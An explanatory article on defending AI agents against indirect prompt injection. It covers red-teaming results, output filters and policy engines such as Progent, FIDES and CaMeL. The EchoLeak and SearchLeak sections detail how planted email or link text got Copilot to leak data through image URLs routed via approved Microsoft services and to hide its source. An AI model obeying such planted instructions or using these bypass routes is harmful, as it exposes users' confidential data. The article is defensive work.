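Google attacks its own models in a similar way. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a suite of adaptive attacks that runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains one of these attacks, in which an attacking model suggests injections and the system under attack returns a probability score that guides the next suggestion. The attacker doesn't know what the user has been discussing, so the injection has to extract private information whatever the topic.

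These tests mostly measure the model's own resistance. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on injections that its automated attackers had found. SecurityWeek reported that one adaptive attack in an email scenario then succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, down from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0. Google also tried defences from the wider research community. IT Brief New Zealand reported that they worked well against basic attacks but less well against adaptive ones.

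OpenAI also has an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it used to train GPT-5.6 against injections. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is again a comparison between models, so it doesn't show how much a filter around either one would add.

People still find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of scenarios where they could compare the participants with an automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively broke every scenario. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest, held in March and April 2025, that tested 22 models. Participants attacked agents built on those models, either by chatting with the agents or by hiding instructions in data. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and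 colleagues (2025) released a dataset of attacks from Microsoft's adaptive challenge.

Since late 2025, Gray Swan has worked with British and American government institutes and the main model developers to run repeated public competitions on indirect prompt injection. Participants try to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or moving money. Dziemian and colleagues turned the results of one competition into a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 harmful behaviours (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026).

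Those attacks no longer adapt once Gray Swan replays them on a new model. Anthropic notes that models used in the competitions usually score worse on the benchmark, because participants tailored their attacks to those models. It therefore reports results only for models that were not used, so its figures measure how well old attacks transfer to a new target. The chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards, while the other developers' public services may have had some switched on.

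A newer Gray Swan event comes closer to testing complete products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injections against production agent harnesses. An attack would have to get past both the model and any checks built around it.

### The chance of success over repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

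1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the formula subtracts this from 1 to get the probability that at least one succeeds. With p = 1% and k = 100, the result is 63%, as in the earlier example of a hundred emails.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's result can be too low or too high. It is too low when an attacker learns from failures, because p rises as the attack goes on. It is too high when p varies between targets and the formula uses the average. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success against half of all assistants and no chance against the other half. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has broken into about 87% of the weak half and none of the rest, or 43% overall.

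Automated attack tools tend to find one trick that works and reuse it with new wording, according to a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). A model that resists the trick once will probably resist most of the rewordings, so a thousand attempts may amount to only a few different ones.

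Published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 are lower than the formula predicts for repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The model is therefore safer than the formula suggests for an average target, but this offers little reassurance to a company whose own assistant is one of the weak ones.

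### The same model with and without safeguards

To measure what a filter adds, a tester has to run the same attacks on the same model with the filter on and off. Anthropic runs this comparison for what it calls prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In its products, a setting called auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

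The coding and computer use tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on new models, with 200 attempts per scenario. A stronger version of Shade was trained for longer on more varied attacks. The browser test replayed attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, ten times per scenario. The safeguard was auto mode in the browser test and the probes alone in the coding and computer use tests.

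| Setting | Model | Successful attempts, without safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without | Scenarios broken, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
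| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% | 2 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The probes cut the stronger Shade's success rate per attempt from 57% to 13% against Fable 5.1 and from 91% to 18% against Opus 5. Shade still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once against Fable 5.1, and all 40 against Opus 5. The probes therefore help substantially against an attacker who gets one try, but hardly at all against one who gets 200 tries and needs only one success.

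The earlier Shade's successes were spread unevenly across scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 2.05% chance of success, Shade would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios after 200 attempts, but it broke only 18. An older system card shows a similar pattern. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If that test also had 14 scenarios, those rates correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios.

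The results for Fable 5.1 partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a separate classifier blocks a request as potentially useful for cyberattacks. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response in the earlier coding test and about 64% in the stronger one. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in the earlier test and 2,826 in the stronger one, but every successful attack in both tests came through Opus 4.8.

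A safeguard against one danger therefore seems to have increased another, by passing requests to a model that resists injection less well. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the requests that trigger the classifier may also carry the more effective attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.2, came out in November with about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing. It should therefore pass fewer requests to the older model.

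Sonnet 5 gives a cleaner comparison because it answered every request itself in the earlier coding test. The probes cut its already low attack success rate by about two thirds in that test, but removed only about a fifth of the successes against the stronger Shade attacker. Anthropic does not explain why the probes helped Sonnet 5 so much less than Fable 5.1 against the same attacker. The benefit of a filter evidently depends on the model behind it and the attacks in use, so a company can't assume that a percentage measured on another system will apply to its own.

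Shade has an unrealistic advantage because it knows the test scenarios and gets 200 tries at each. But it was trained against earlier models, and Anthropic does not report giving it feedback from the probes, whereas Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker feedback from the detectors. An attacker who could practise against the current probes would probably do better than Shade.

The zeros for auto mode in the browser test also rest on few attacks. Only 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, so auto mode had roughly that many to stop. Attacks also had a 0.00% success rate against Opus 5 with auto mode in a test of 72 scenarios that Anthropic commissioned. However, the security researcher wunderwuzzi later reported success rates of up to 80% in a small sample of targeted attacks in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026).

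### Do filters make attacks costlier and easier to notice?

Google argues that layered defences force attackers either to use more resources or to choose methods that are easier to identify. A filter would then be worth having even if a determined attacker can get past it.

Anthropic's figures partly support the claim that safeguards increase the effort an attack takes. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, an attacker would need an average of 1/p attempts for a first success. For Fable 5.1 against the stronger Shade, that is about two attempts without the probes and eight with them. Needing four times as many attempts may deter someone sending the same crude message to many strangers. It would hardly deter someone who wants a particular company's files, if sending another email takes no effort.

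Training the model can also make attacks harder. The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers trained small models to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of 40 scenarios chosen because they were known weak spots. Prompt Guard, the outside filter in the comparison, blocked slightly more under one of the attacks, but the agent using it completed only about 16% of users' tasks. Help Net Security attributes this to the filter discarding the whole email or document, including the data the agent needed. An attacker who can't steal a file may therefore still be able to stop the agent from completing its task.

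Failed attempts give defenders a chance to notice an attack. In both coding tests on Fable 5.1, the probes stopped about three and a half attempts that would otherwise have succeeded for each one that got through. If the system recorded those blocks and someone read the records in time, defenders would often get several warnings before a persistent attacker succeeded. Anthropic says that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection, but its injection tests do not measure by how much. Shade could keep trying after any number of failures, whereas a real security team might block the sender after the first.

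An attacker can also avoid leaving those warnings. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and each recipient's company may see only one attempt. The model's provider or the email service might notice the pattern if it looks across customers. The attacker can also practise elsewhere. Gray Swan chose its benchmark attacks because they worked on several models, and some of the browser attacks written for Opus 4.7 still worked on newer Claude models. An attacker with an account on the same email assistant could make all the failed attempts there and send the office worker's company only the version that works.

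## What can be stopped after the model has answered?

An output filter can remove private data, dangerous links and harmful passages from an answer before the user or the user's browser receives it. It cannot undo anything an agent has already done with its tools. Many applications also display an answer while the model is still writing it, so users may see a passage before the filter can remove it.

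### Redacting personal data and secrets

A redaction filter searches the answer for strings that look sensitive. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's version, which combines rules, regular expressions and small classifiers to find 13 kinds of personal information, such as names, card numbers and passport numbers. A separate component decides whether to pass, mask or block the text, so a company can apply European privacy rules in one place and Californian rules in another without changing the detectors. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers either reject the whole text or replace the sensitive part with a tag such as NAME-1. Customers can also add patterns of their own, such as one for internal account numbers.

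Pattern matching suits data with a fixed format. A filter that recognises a sixteen-digit card number may miss the same number spelled out in words, and a pattern is unlikely to catch a salary of 84,000 euros if the model gives it as "a bit over eighty thousand".

Confidential documents have no fixed form, so OneShield compares the answer with the documents a company wants to protect. A quick search by meaning finds likely matches. A slower comparison of the wording then checks them for verbatim or nearly verbatim reuse, so it misses a good paraphrase.

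Whether to redact an answer also depends on who will read it. The office worker is allowed to read the confidential file, so a filter that hid its contents from her would make the email assistant less useful without keeping anything from the attacker.

### Checking the format

A schema is a fixed description of what an answer must contain. The recruiter's system that scores CVs might require a candidate number, a score from 0 to 10 and a yes or no on whether to interview. The application rejects anything else, including stray text or a link. Some systems enforce the schema while the model is writing, by preventing it from choosing any token that would break the format.

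If a candidate's hidden text gets the model to return a score of 10 and a "yes", the answer still passes a schema check. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, points out that schema checks cannot reliably stop prompt injection, because natural language has no strict structure to validate. They do limit how much data an attacker can extract. A score and a yes or no leave almost no room for stolen data, but a free-text field for the recruiter's comments could hold it.

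Checking whether an answer is true requires something to compare it with. OneShield retrieves a passage from a trusted source, and a small model judges whether the answer agrees with it. On 2,000 test items about large companies, such as who runs Apple, the model judged correctly 87.5% of the time. No trusted source contains the correct score for a job candidate, so this method would not help the recruiter.

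### Classifying an answer as harmful

Harm classifiers score the model's answer against a threshold, as the input classifiers described earlier do for the input. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes one that grades text for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm at four severity levels, and by default filters anything rated medium or higher. It would not catch a leaked project plan, which would score as safe in all four categories.

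Companies can add their own categories. IBM's health-advice detector flags answers that recommend a course of action to a patient. It caught 88.8% of such advice in a public test set, and about 87% of what it flagged was advice.

### Holding the answer or checking it as it streams

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Judgment to Interference* that when a classifier needs the complete answer, the application must either show the text immediately and withdraw it if the classifier flags it, or keep the user waiting until the check is done.

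LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to model providers. Its *Bedrock Guardrails* documentation says that, by default, the user sees nothing until the scan is complete and then receives the whole answer at once. Amazon's own default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, is to hold back one or more chunks at a time and scan each before release. Amazon also has an asynchronous mode that sends text immediately and scans it in the background, so the user may read inappropriate content before the filter blocks the rest. This mode does not support masking of sensitive information, presumably because text can't be masked after the user has received it.

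*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the delays by replaying stored answers. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 sentence-like pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. The table adds the writing time for a model that produces 40 tokens a second. Its last row follows AWS's description.

| Method | First text appears after | Delay added to the full answer | Text shown before a block |
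|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything, check once | 4.04 seconds | 36 ms | None |
| Pause after each piece to check it | 0.29 seconds | 576 ms | Pieces that passed |
| Check each piece while the model writes the next | 0.29 seconds | 36 ms | Pieces that passed |
| Show everything, check in the background | Almost at once | None | Everything up to the verdict |

Checking in parallel adds so little delay because the model takes 250 milliseconds to write the next piece, far longer than the check takes. At 320 tokens a second, the checks start to fall behind, and the added delay rises to about 100 milliseconds.

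Judging an unfinished answer is harder. Yu and colleagues ran several classifiers on partial answers and counted a safe answer as wrongly flagged if the classifier flagged any partial version of it. On their test set, which includes the model's reasoning, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of safe answers and a Qwen model built to judge complete text flagged 45%. Their own classifier, trained on partial answers, caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, averaged over five test sets, and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. Part of its lead on their test set probably comes from training on similar data, but it also caught more unsafe answers within two sentences on the other four.

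Li and colleagues' monitor scores each token as it appears and stops the answer once it has classified a set number of tokens as harmful. Lowering that number stops harmful answers sooner but interrupts more harmless ones. The monitor reached a macro F1 above 0.95 after processing an average of 18% of each answer.

In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba and Wataoka (2026) train a classifier to forecast how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be, using many sampled continuations of each opening. The classifier reached an F1 of 88.2 on users' prompts, which it could read in full, and 81.9 on streamed answers. The two figures come from different test data, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the missing text lowers the score.

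Blocking an offensive paragraph late still does some good, since the user reads one bad sentence instead of ten. But a late block may not help against a link or image that carries stolen data, because a single line can do all the damage.

### Links and images

Links and images can both carry stolen data out in their web addresses, but the user has to click a link, whereas the browser loads an image automatically.

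Researchers had reported such leaks well before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a clickable link. Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon fixed a similar problem in its business assistant, Q, by no longer rendering links.

A sanitiser can delete every link and image, allow only those with addresses on an approved list, or remove only those that look suspicious. Deleting them all is safest but also removes links the user wanted. Many products therefore use an approved list, as Copilot did.

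### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data from those searches by sending an employee a single email. The attack worked when the employee asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that email, without the employee clicking anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account. Aim sold guardrails for such assistants, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

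Copilot already had several defences. An input classifier screened retrieved text for injections, but it let through the email, which was written as instructions to an employee and never mentioned an AI. A filter on the answer removed links to outside sites but missed some ways of writing a link or image in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot uses.

The browser was the next obstacle, because Copilot's web page allowed images only from a list of approved sites, which blocked the researchers' own server. They searched the list for a site that would fetch an outside address on request. The first one they found worked only if the employee accepted an invitation, but the second, another Microsoft service, needed no action from anyone. Copilot usually cited its sources, which might have alerted the employee, but the email contained an instruction not to mention it.

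Two of the defences stopped the simplest version of the attack, so the researchers had to improve it, but none stopped the final version.

Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Based on public reports, Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes some types of links and embedded images from outside messages before they reach the model. They also write, from the same reports, that Microsoft added options to restrict the use of outside communications.

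Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers. The vulnerability record at GCVE (2025), a public database, includes a 14 June 2025 entry by the American cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. The record classes EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise output before another program (here, the browser) uses it.

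Google published its approach two days after the disclosure. Gemini blocks all outside images, so Google calls EchoLeak's image attack "not applicable" to it. Links get weaker protection. Gemini relies on Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, to decide which links to remove, and an attacker's newly registered site might not have a bad reputation yet, though the user would still have to click the link.

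Microsoft (2025) calls a fixed rule of this kind a deterministic defence, meaning that it stops a particular attack however the model behaves. This guarantee holds only for the cases the rule covers. Copilot's link filter was also a fixed rule, and it failed because it overlooked one way of writing links. Microsoft says in the same post that it responds to reports of such attacks by blocking the whole class, including variants.

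A variant still appeared in June 2026. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, in Copilot's enterprise search. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained instructions for Copilot, and the resulting answer included an image. Copilot had a safeguard that turned image markup into harmless text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it streamed, had already requested the image. As in EchoLeak, the request went through an approved Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses, this time Bing.

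Varonis recommends sanitising the answer as it is displayed and checking whether any approved sites fetch web addresses on request. Holding back the whole answer would also have closed the timing gap, but users would have had the wait shown in the table.

### A file sent through a tool call

Copilot could not send email by itself, so EchoLeak's attacker had to get the data out through the displayed answer. An output filter was therefore at least in the right place. The office worker's email assistant can send mail, so data could also leave in an email that a filter on the displayed answer would not check.

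The harness has already sent the confidential file by the time the model writes its summary of the morning's messages. The model might write that six messages came in and the project is on schedule. That summary contains no personal data, suspicious links or harmful language, and it fits any schema for summaries. Holding it back for a few seconds would not undo the sending of the file.

Researchers demonstrated a similar theft, named ShadowLeak, against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the agent had access to a Gmail inbox and the web, and an email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive data and open a web address that included that data.

 

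That analysis, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adds that the request came from the provider's side, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its own computers might have no record of it. The attack worked every time the researchers tested it.

A company could run the same redaction filter on outgoing mail, where it would catch a card number pasted into the body of a message. But a call that attaches a file may contain only the file's name and the recipient's address, in which case the filter would have to open the file to find anything. Microsoft describes an even smaller leak, in which an agent reveals one bit of information by whether it makes a harmless-looking call. To stop the forwarding, a check has to run before the call and consider which file is going to whom.

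## How does a policy engine decide whether an agent may act?

A policy engine checks each tool call that an agent proposes against written rules before the harness carries it out. A rule that confidential files may not go to outside addresses is enough to keep the confidential file inside the company, even if the engine doesn't recognise the attack. Cloud providers already sell engines like this. Research designs also track where each piece of data came from. They stopped nearly all the attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark, but one of them, Microsoft's FIDES, completed only 50% of harmless tasks on average, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

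### One tool call, from proposal to decision

Suppose the email assistant's model proposes to send a file. An enforcement point, often a gateway between the harness and the tools, pauses the call. It adds facts that the model did not supply, such as which employee is signed in and how the company has classified the file. The policy engine checks the identity, tool, arguments (here the recipient, message and attachment) and classification against its rules, then allows the call, denies it or refers it to a person. After a denial, the harness usually gives the model an error message so it can continue with the rest of the task. The enforcement point records the decision in case it is needed as evidence.

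A short policy for the assistant might read:

```
1. Allow reading any mail or file that the signed-in user may read.
2. Allow sending mail if every recipient is inside the company.
3. Deny sending mail if a confidential file is attached
   and any recipient is outside the company.
4. Ask the user before sending any other mail to an outside address.
5. Deny everything else.
```

The worker asks the assistant to send a project schedule to a colleague in finance. The recipient is inside the company, so rule 2 allows the call. Later she asks for a summary of her morning's messages, and the attacker's email causes the model to issue a call to forward the confidential file. Rule 3 denies that call however the email is worded, because the engine never reads the email.

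The policy also gives wrong results in some cases. If the model pastes the file's text into the message instead of attaching the file, rule 3 does not apply, and rule 4 leaves the decision to the worker. Rule 3 also prevents her from sending the file to the company's outside lawyers, even when she has a good reason to.

Rule 5 is a default-deny rule. When the company adds a tool for posting to social media, the assistant can't use it until someone writes a rule that permits it. If tools were allowed by default, an attacker could use any tool the company forgot to write a rule for.

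The SANS Institute, which sells security training, and AWS recommend default-deny in joint guidance for companies that run agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that the guidance calls default-deny at the tool call the most critical pattern in agent security and gives its general principle as "The model is never the control." AWS sells a policy engine, so the advice suits its business, but detectors and trained resistance have repeatedly failed under adaptive attack, which supports the same conclusion.

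### Rule languages

Companies usually write such rules in a language designed for the purpose. AWS created Cedar, in which each rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope and a condition. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a refund only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. Rule 3 of the email policy could look like this:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"send_mail", resource)
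when {
  context.attachment_label == "confidential" &&
  context.has_outside_recipient
};
```

AWS's gateway for agents blocks every call by default, and rules written in the Cedar policy language permit particular calls. AWS made the policy engine generally available in March 2026. Cedar rules can only permit or forbid a call, so a company that wants a person to approve some calls has to build that step outside Cedar.

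Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, can return any answer the policy's author defines. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a Rego rule for an agent that posts messages to a Teams channel. The rule looks up the channel's members and compares them with the people allowed to read the message. If every member may read it, the post goes ahead; otherwise, the rule prompts the user with a list of the people who would newly see the information. The rule skips the comparison when nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, on the assumption that the user then intends to share the message.

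Some products accept rules in plain English. AWS converts them into policies, which its engine then applies as fixed rules. Google, in a preview released in November 2026, has a language model judge each tool call while the agent is running. According to Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026), the model checks the call against the company's written rules and the user's request. In Google's example, hidden text in a planning document tells a finance agent to delete draft forecasts. The model blocks the deletion because the user never requested it.

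The same check should stop the email assistant's forwarding even without rule 3. But Google warns that verdicts may vary, and recommends a trial in which the judge records its verdicts without blocking anything. The judge also reads the conversation, so like other LLM judges, it may be open to injection.

### Credentials limited to the user

A policy engine works best when the agent holds few permissions. Many companies give an agent one powerful account and rely on the agent to show each employee only what that employee may see. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes the alternative, scoped credentials. The agent passes the employee's identity to each database or service, which applies its own access rules. A salesperson without access to finance records can't get them through the agent, whatever it requests on her behalf.

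Scoped credentials stop an agent from reaching data that its user cannot reach. They wouldn't protect the confidential file, because the office worker is allowed both to read it and to send mail.

A company can also keep passwords and keys away from the model by having a separate program add the key when it makes the call and return only the result. *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, an SC Media article from the security company Sophos, points out that in the simplest version the agent still writes the web request, so an attacker can make it send the request, key included, to the wrong server. A safer version lets the agent choose only among fixed operations.

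### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's term "lethal trifecta" describes an agent that can read private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally. An attacker can use such an agent to steal data. Under the broader Agents Rule of Two, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself.

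The email assistant does all three. It would be safe from this theft if it could not send mail, or if it read only internal messages, but it would then be much less useful. According to SC Media, the danger comes with usefulness, and pilot projects have failed because companies restricted their agents too much. A finer approach lets the agent keep all three abilities but prevents it from combining them unsafely during a particular task.

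### Progent writes rules for each task

The office worker's policy has to cover every job she might give the assistant, so it permits far more than a summary requires. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a separate policy for each task. The model reads only the user's request and the list of tools, so planted text can't influence the first version. For "summarise my morning's messages", it might allow the agent to read mail and nothing else. The engine blocks any call that no rule allows, including the forwarding.

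Some tasks need more permissions partway through. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list, which the agent reads only after opening the email, requires reading other messages and posting a summary to Slack. The language model then proposes a new policy, this time after reading text that an attacker may have written.

Progent therefore checks each change with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules permits anything that another does not. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The system accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

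A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Restricting Slack messages to Alice passes this test. Adding permission to email a stranger fails it, and the change then needs approval. The company can send such requests to a person, refuse them all or accept them all. Only 6% of the updates in tests on AgentDojo needed approval.

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and left task completion roughly unchanged. Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion in this test to imitate a careless user, so the reduction came from the language model writing sensible rules, not from the solver's guarantee. The first policy without updates reduced the success rate to 2.5%, and having a person review every policy and expansion reduced it to zero.

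### FIDES tracks where data came from

FIDES is the system in Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It gives every piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and its readers are those allowed to read both:

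R = R₁ ∩ R₂.

The engine then applies two rules before a tool call. The first is that an action with consequences must not depend on untrusted data. The second is that information may go only to people on its list of readers.

Microsoft gives an example that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to reply to his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has written to ask about the figures, which he isn't yet allowed to see. Only people allowed to read both messages may read a reply based on them. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco without asking.

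In the email assistant, either rule would stop the theft. The attacker's email makes everything the model does next untrusted, and the attacker is not on the file's list of readers. Pasting the file's text into the message wouldn't get around the rules, because the text keeps its labels.

Applied this simply, the rules would also block much ordinary work. If the worker asked the assistant to summarise her messages and send the summary to her manager, the send would become untrusted as soon as the assistant read the first outside email. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the main model. It stores the emails under a name such as "emails_0" and shows the main model only that name. A second, quarantined model with no access to tools reads the emails and writes the summary, which FIDES stores as "summary_0". The main model then sends "summary_0" to the manager without having read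 the emails or the summary. An attacker could still corrupt the summary but could not change who receives it.

An agent's next step sometimes depends on untrusted text. For example, a user may ask it to create a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting. FIDES can have the quarantined model read the email and restrict its answer to "yes" or "no". A single bit is very unlikely to carry a working injection, so a policy may let the main model read the answer and continue.

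### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, also separates a privileged model from a quarantined one. The privileged model writes a complete plan as a short Python program before the agent opens any data (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The program can contain branches, but text the agent reads later can't add a step to it. An interpreter runs the program and records each value's sources and permitted readers.

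One of CaMeL's sample programs reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a tool call, but might get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. To prevent this, CaMeL needs a further rule, such as requiring a recipient's address to come from a trusted source. The interpreter tracks where the address came from, so under this rule it would block the note even if the address were genuine, because the address came from the channel.

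### Results on AgentDojo

The tests used different models and setups, so the table does not rank the three systems.

| System | Attacks that succeed, without and with the system | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same with and without |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 attacks and none | 84% without, 50% with |
| CaMeL, five models in a version with several agents | 12.9% and 0.2% | Not comparable; 49 of 97 in a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5 |

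The percentages for FIDES are averages over AgentDojo's four environments. An ordinary agent under the same rules completed only 42% of tasks, so much of the loss comes from the rules themselves. Hiding untrusted text recovered 8 points of the loss, and 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. Many of the remaining failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted.

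The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could come through a field mislabeled as trusted. AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successes, which they inspected and judged harmless or wrongly scored.

The attack figures for CaMeL come from Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They switched off all rules about data, so their test shows how much CaMeL gains from planning in advance. They also found that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't hold for a group of agents. One agent can copy untrusted text into the instructions it gives another, which then treats the text as its user's request. Sending instructions and data between agents separately reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%.

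Sources differ on how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, CaMeL completed barely half the tasks, but they did not test an unprotected agent for comparison, and at least 22 of the failures happened because the small model's plan did not accomplish the task. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss in completed tasks from their own version tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest. The loss with today's best models is therefore probably smaller than the older figures suggest.

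Newer models also resist more of the AgentDojo attacks on their own, so these systems have fewer to stop. Without any defence, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent lowered that to 0.5%. Attacks that adapt to the policy would be a harder test, but few exist. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, in which Progent withstood a single attack template. Shi and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that exploits users' mistakes, and report that Progent still blocked much of it.

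### Why tracking labels blocks so much

An agent's labels can only become stricter as it reads. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that once an agent lacks the trust or the permitted readers for a call, reading more cannot restore them. One outside email can therefore keep an agent from sending anything for the rest of a task.

The system offers three ways to recover. A person or a program can approve one exact call, a trusted filter can remove the sensitive part of the data, or the agent can start a temporary copy of itself to read the untrusted text. The copy returns only an answer from a fixed list, and the original agent keeps its old labels. The agent completed between 64% and 91% of tasks this way, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The runs used rules written for those tasks, and the corresponding author works for Archestra, a software vendor.

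Dividing work among several agents can keep labels from spreading. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the loss of useful work. But the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.

The extra model calls also cost money. *SPIDES* (2026) applies the approach to web-browsing agents and estimates a cost of $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without protection.

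### Adoption by late 2026

As of late 2026, no widely used agent product appears to have adopted Progent, FIDES or CaMeL as its standard protection. SC Media wrote in 2026 that no mainstream harness, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or similar designs.

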